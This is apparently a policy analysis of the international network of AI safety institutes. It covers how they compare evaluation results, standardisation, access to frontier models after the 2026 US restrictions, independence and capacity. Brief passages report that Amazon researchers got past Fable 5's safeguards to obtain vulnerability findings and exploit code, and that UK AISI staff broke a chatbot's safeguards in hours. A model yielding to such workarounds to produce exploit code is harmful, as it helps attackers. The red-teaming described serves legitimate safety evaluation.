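Suppose Institute A and Institute B test the same model on the same 100 hacking tasks. Institute A gives the model basic instructions and one attempt at each task. Institute B improves its instructions first, allows ten attempts at each task and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

With the basic instructions, the model always solves 20 tasks, never solves 40 and has an even chance on each attempt at the other 40. The better instructions move ten tasks from "never" to "always". Ten attempts are almost certain to produce at least one success on a task with even odds, so the expected scores are:

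| | One attempt | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 40% | 60% |
| Improved instructions | 50% | 70% |

Institute A would report 40 per cent and Institute B 70 per cent for the same model. A government that wanted extra safeguards for any model above 60 per cent would get opposite advice from them.

The recommendation to agree on a purpose would do the most to close the gap. To measure what a determined attacker could achieve, both institutes should improve their instructions and count the best of ten attempts, which gives 70 per cent. To measure what an ordinary user would see, both should use basic instructions and average the attempts, which gives 40 per cent. Institute B could still make ten attempts per task, because averaging them makes the score less dependent on luck without raising its expected value. Institute B should also have tuned its instructions on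 separate tasks, since otherwise some of the ten-point improvement might apply only to these 100 tasks.

But members do not say how many attempts to allow or how to count them. They ask evaluators to choose what suits their purpose and budget, and to record their choice. Both institutes could follow all of this advice and still publish 40 and 70 per cent, though their readers could at least see why. A standard for comparing models would have to go further, perhaps by defining a "single-attempt score" and a "best-of-ten score" that every laboratory calculates in the same way.

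### From guidance to a standard

UK AISI says the institutes agreed on the document among themselves. The text lists the ten members but no authors, and records no vote. Companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting where members marked its completion, but national standards bodies did not vote on it as they would on an ISO standard.

The members' advice is voluntary, and they word it with "should" throughout. Some of it would be fairly easy to turn into requirements, because an auditor could check whether an evaluator kept full logs, labelled the code version, reported uncertainty and used separate questions for the final test. Other advice is too vague for this. For example, an auditor could not easily fail an evaluator for choosing an inappropriate number of questions, because the document does not give a number.

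So far, the institutes' work has been used most clearly by the institutes themselves. The 2025 testers used CAISI's version of Cybench even though the US did not take part, and the July document combines American, British and Singaporean guidance. Neither the document nor UK AISI's announcement reports that ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC or a regulator has adopted any of it, and neither mentions a plan to submit it to a standards body. A committee could still have borrowed from it without announcing it. It is also too early to expect a finished standard, since even a fast ISO project that began in July 2026 would normally finish no sooner than January 2028.

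The EU's code of practice takes nothing from the July document, because the Commission published the final code a year earlier. The EU AI Office is the Network member best placed to bring the document into EU rules, because it is a regulator and helped run the tests of hacking agents (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The Office could treat the Network's advice as a sign of good practice when it assesses a company's evaluations, without waiting for a standard from CEN or CENELEC.

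The institutes' quickest way to influence an ISO standard may be through NIST. Its consortium is writing first drafts for standards committees, and these could easily include ideas from AI 800-2 that the Network has endorsed. However, other countries might see the resulting standard as an American proposal.

### Do common methods matter more than formal status?

The institutes have some evidence that common methods are worth more than formal status. In the pilot, three of them found and fixed a misleading score within about two months, before a standards committee would normally have finished voting on whether to start a project. They could also change their approach for the next exercise without needing permission. In the example of Institutes A and B, a formal standard would not have helped if it had left the number of attempts open.

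Common methods may be enough for the G7's current purposes. The discussions that ministers promised in Paris need experts who accept one another's results, and a standard would add little.

Formal status matters more when someone does not want to cooperate. A developer with a poor score can reject the Network's guidance as the opinion of ten members, and a country outside the Network can say that nobody consulted it. Both would find it harder to dismiss a standard that national bodies had approved. A company that could be fined also needs to know in advance which test the regulator will accept.

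Reproducing test results and setting standards are not really alternatives, because a committee that standardised a test too early would be formalising one that laboratories could not yet reproduce. So far, the institutes have shown that they can reproduce one another's scores on school maths. The case for common methods would be much stronger if several institutes independently tested the same new model for a dangerous ability and got the same result.

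## Whether the institutes have the access, independence and capacity the role needs

Several institutes can test the same new model only if they have access to it and enough skilled staff, and their results will matter abroad only if other governments believe them. Access was the least secure of these conditions in 2026, because the US government twice restricted which foreigners could use new American models.

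### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

CAISI signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that Microsoft has a similar agreement with UK AISI. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power to demand access to a model.

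| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| What it can get | Models before release, but no information about how companies trained them | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Whatever an evaluation needs, including source code and the model's weights |
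| If a developer refuses | No penalty | No penalty | A fine |

Removing the safeguards matters because a model that refuses to plan a cyber-attack may still be able to carry one out. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI can test in classified settings and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports a gap in what UK AISI knows about training.

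The EU AI Office's powers go further than either agreement. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the same access a developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off its logs so the developer cannot watch the test. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can evaluate a model when a company's written answers are not enough, or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk.

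The Office does not seem to have used this power yet. It sent its first requests for information in late August, some of them about security and outside evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The Commission is still building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

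So far, voluntary arrangements have produced access faster than legal powers. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. In May, the EU AI Office's director told the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not produced access, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 only in September, although it got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that nobody has said whether the new legal powers led to this access. The Office could not enforce those powers for most of the period from April to September, so the delay is weak evidence of how well they work.

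### Why allies may not share what they find

Two institutes with access to the same model might still be unable to compare their results, because developers give evaluators information that competitors would like to have, such as how their safeguards work. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission must keep business secrets confidential, and the outside experts it hires for evaluations must promise to do the same, so a British official could not get the Commission's file simply by asking.

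National security is a second barrier. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. This is often sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make one. But an ally may then be told that a model failed a test without being told what the test was, so it cannot check the result.

The institutes also do different jobs. The EU AI Office tests models partly to find out whether a company has broken the law. If a developer voluntarily gave UK AISI a model and the results reached the Commission, the Commission might use them to build a case against the developer, which would probably share less next time. CAISI's work includes informing the US government about international competition in AI, so a European developer might worry about where its data would go.

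Allies can get around some of this by sharing their methods and letting each institute run the test itself. That works only if every institute has access to the model, which the US put in doubt in June.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, under Project Glasswing. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

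On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. This is believed to be the first time the US has applied export controls to particular AI models and not just to the chips that run them, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

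The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was not dangerous because weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tried, so others could repeat the comparison.

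The G7 summit at Évian opened three days after the order. At dinner on the first evening, representatives of several countries asked Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to diplomatic sources in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Emmanuel Macron predicted progress within weeks and argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment, as Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

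No scheme seems to have come of this. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls it a summit compromise, but the diplomats described only exploratory talks. Instead, the US changed its own policy. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

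Allies regained access to Fable 5 but gained no right to keep it. The US Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), and in early July the EU was still asking for access to Mythos. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for tests, but its announcement contains no similar promise to foreign institutes.

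The worst part for those institutes was the timing, because G7 governments were discussing the model with the minister who had cut off their experts' access to it. CAISI, the institute best placed to keep testing it, belonged to his department. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such restrictions weaken the shared evidence that governments would need in an AI-related crisis. When institutes met in Seoul in July, delegates asked that the US government share relevant information before taking similar action again, according to Yoo's *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (2026).

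### Testing a model from another country

The US restricted access again in September, this time only for testers. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1, but the institute had already tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

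Britain lobbied against the restriction, and the US dropped it after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount. By 12 October UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was confident that testing would continue, but that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

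The American official's reason is understandable, since a government that learns of a flaw in its own power grid will want to fix it before telling anyone else. But the time before a release is short. If American agencies used all 30 days that Order 14409 lets them request and the company then released the model immediately, UK AISI would have no time to test it first.

An institute outside the US therefore needs permission from the developer and, in practice, from the US government. The EU's legal powers help only with getting the developer's. If the Commission demanded a model that the US had forbidden Anthropic to share with foreigners, the company would have to break either US or EU rules. The Commission could fine the company, but a fine would not give European testers the model.

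Institutes can study open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download and run them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an institute that loses access to American models can still study similar abilities a few months later. That may be soon enough to inform a G20 text that takes a year to negotiate, but it would be little help in an emergency involving a model that has just been released.

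Two events would show that access is secure. The first is that, for a year, institutes outside the US test every leading developer's most capable model before release, including one that worries the US government. The second is that the EU AI Office demands a model from a reluctant developer and finishes evaluating it in time to affect a decision. Neither has happened yet. An institute would also have to be free to share some results in order to offer evidence to other governments. It would be a good sign if two institutes could both read an evaluation of an unreleased model.

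### Advisers who answer to ministers

Ministers can change an institute's purpose quickly, as they did in London and Washington in 2025. Kyle (2025) explained UK AISI's new name in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days after announcing it. CAISI later renegotiated the old US institute's agreements with developers to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions, so the change of government also affected the terms on which CAISI gets models.

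This closeness arguably makes institutes better advisers. In May 2026 Jade Leung was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister, so a worrying result could reach the prime minister directly. Some of the institute's staff came from the intelligence agencies, and it works with those agencies on new threats. An independent body would probably see less secret information and wait longer for meetings. Ministers also answer to voters, which gives them a better claim than researchers to decide which risks deserve public money.

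Foreign governments may see the same closeness as a reason for doubt. If UK AISI publishes nothing about a new American model, a Brazilian negotiator cannot tell whether the tests found nothing, the results are secret, or a minister wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. The reports the institute does publish could all be accurate and still give a misleading overall picture.

The June episode illustrates the problem. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders learned of a government institute's judgement from the company that benefited from it. That judgement seems at odds with the decision to ban foreigners from using the model. Perhaps nobody asked CAISI before the order, its researchers reached their view only afterwards, or Lutnick heard it and gave more weight to something else.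 In any of these cases, CAISI's place in Lutnick's department did not ensure that its experts' view decided the matter.

Institutes that report mainly to ministers may also be slow to respond to anyone else. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that UK AISI took almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. One scheduling dispute is weak evidence, but it matters because Parliament is the most obvious check on how ministers use the institute.

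Ministers may also have new reasons to influence it. By September 2026 Narayan's title covered the Cabinet Office and a department that combines business, innovation, science and trade, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A department that wants American companies to invest in Britain might not welcome a harsh report on one of their models.

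Institutes also need some independence from companies. Many of UK AISI's staff come from AI companies, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, later joined Anthropic. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, sold his Anthropic shares after he joined. When the European Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate models, EU rules require it to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. Such rules limit a company's influence over a test but don't limit the influence of the government that ordered it.

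On balance, closeness helps an institute brief its own negotiators but makes it harder to persuade other countries. Under Burnham's G20 plan, UK AISI would do both. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it can be an honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, which might reassure countries that distrust both the United States and China. But the institute depends on American companies and the White House for access to models, so it may hesitate to publish something that could lose it access to the next one.

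Ministers could reduce the problem by choosing what an institute studies but letting it decide when and how to publish. Many governments treat their statistics offices this way, because few people would trust unemployment figures that a minister could hold back. An institute would best show its independence by publishing a finding its government disliked and still keeping its director, budget and access to models.

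### Who can test a frontier model alone

| Institute | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 100 | £360 million (about $480 million), period not stated |
| CAISI | Not reported | About $10 million in 2026 |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit | Not reported |

The UK AISI and CAISI figures come from The New York Times. The EU AI Office figures come from Virkkunen's reply to a European Parliament question, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web reports that the Office began enforcement with a team of 36, which may be a different count of roughly the same people.

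The budgets are hard to compare without knowing how many years the British money covers. But even spread over ten years, it would give UK AISI about $48 million a year, nearly five times what CAISI received in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* puts UK AISI's public funding at only £100 million, which could be an earlier figure. Spread over the three years since 2023, that would still be more a year than CAISI's budget.

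Comparable recent figures for the seven other members of the Network are harder to find, but their public record suggests that they are smaller. Australia opened its institute only in 2026, and Singapore, which led much of the joint testing, worked mostly on models that were already available. None of the seven is publicly known to have tested a leading American model for dangerous abilities on its own before the model's release.

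UK AISI can clearly test advanced models once it has access to them. In spring 2026, its staff got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They have also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. But recruitment is difficult because the institute pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and AI companies have offered some of them millions.

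CAISI can probably test a frontier model alone too, judging by its 40 evaluations. It can also call on experts from other agencies, so its budget understates what the US government can do. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that CAISI had less staff and computing power for rigorous testing than the big technology companies, but she thought the agreements with developers could help (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, 2026). Anthropic has since offered computing power for government tests, which makes them cheaper but leaves the tester more dependent on the company.

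The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers but has achieved less with them so far. Most of its safety unit have technical backgrounds, and ENISA can help with cybersecurity. But IAPP reported that officials in the Office considered it understaffed in the spring. Even if a developer handed over a model's weights, the Office might not be able to make good use of them until the Commission's own testing facilities are ready.

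### Sharing tools and dividing the work

Small institutes can save a lot of work by using tools built by others. UK AISI publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the standard tool for governments, companies and private testing firms. They also suggest that UK AISI should help set requirements for testing firms, and that Britain's national accreditation service could certify firms that meet them. Governments could buy some tests from those firms and keep their own experts for the most sensitive ones.

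An error in shared software can affect every institute that uses it. If all three institutes in the 2024 pilot had used the same faulty program to extract answers, they would have agreed on the wrong maths score. A sensible compromise would be to share software for routine tests but repeat important ones with separate code.

Dividing the subjects could save even more. One institute might specialise in cyber-attacks, another in biology and a third in how safeguards work in different languages. Kenya or Australia would then not need a full team of biologists, and the Network could cover more risks with the same number of people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI could work on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

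But this plan depends on access and trust. If Britain did all the cyber testing and Singapore all the language testing, each would have to send the other its results, including the confidential parts, and both would lose a way to check the other's work. When the White House told developers to keep their models from UK AISI for 17 days, a Network that relied on Britain for cyber testing would have had only CAISI to turn to. At least two institutes should therefore be able to test for each serious danger, preferably with one of them outside the US.

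The Network would show that it has enough capacity if two or more institutes independently tested the same new model for a dangerous ability within about a month of its release, and could do so again for the next model. Smaller members could be judged more fairly on whether they can run another institute's evaluation with their own staff and explain any difference in the result. Several have already come close to this in the joint exercises, though on older or less capable models.
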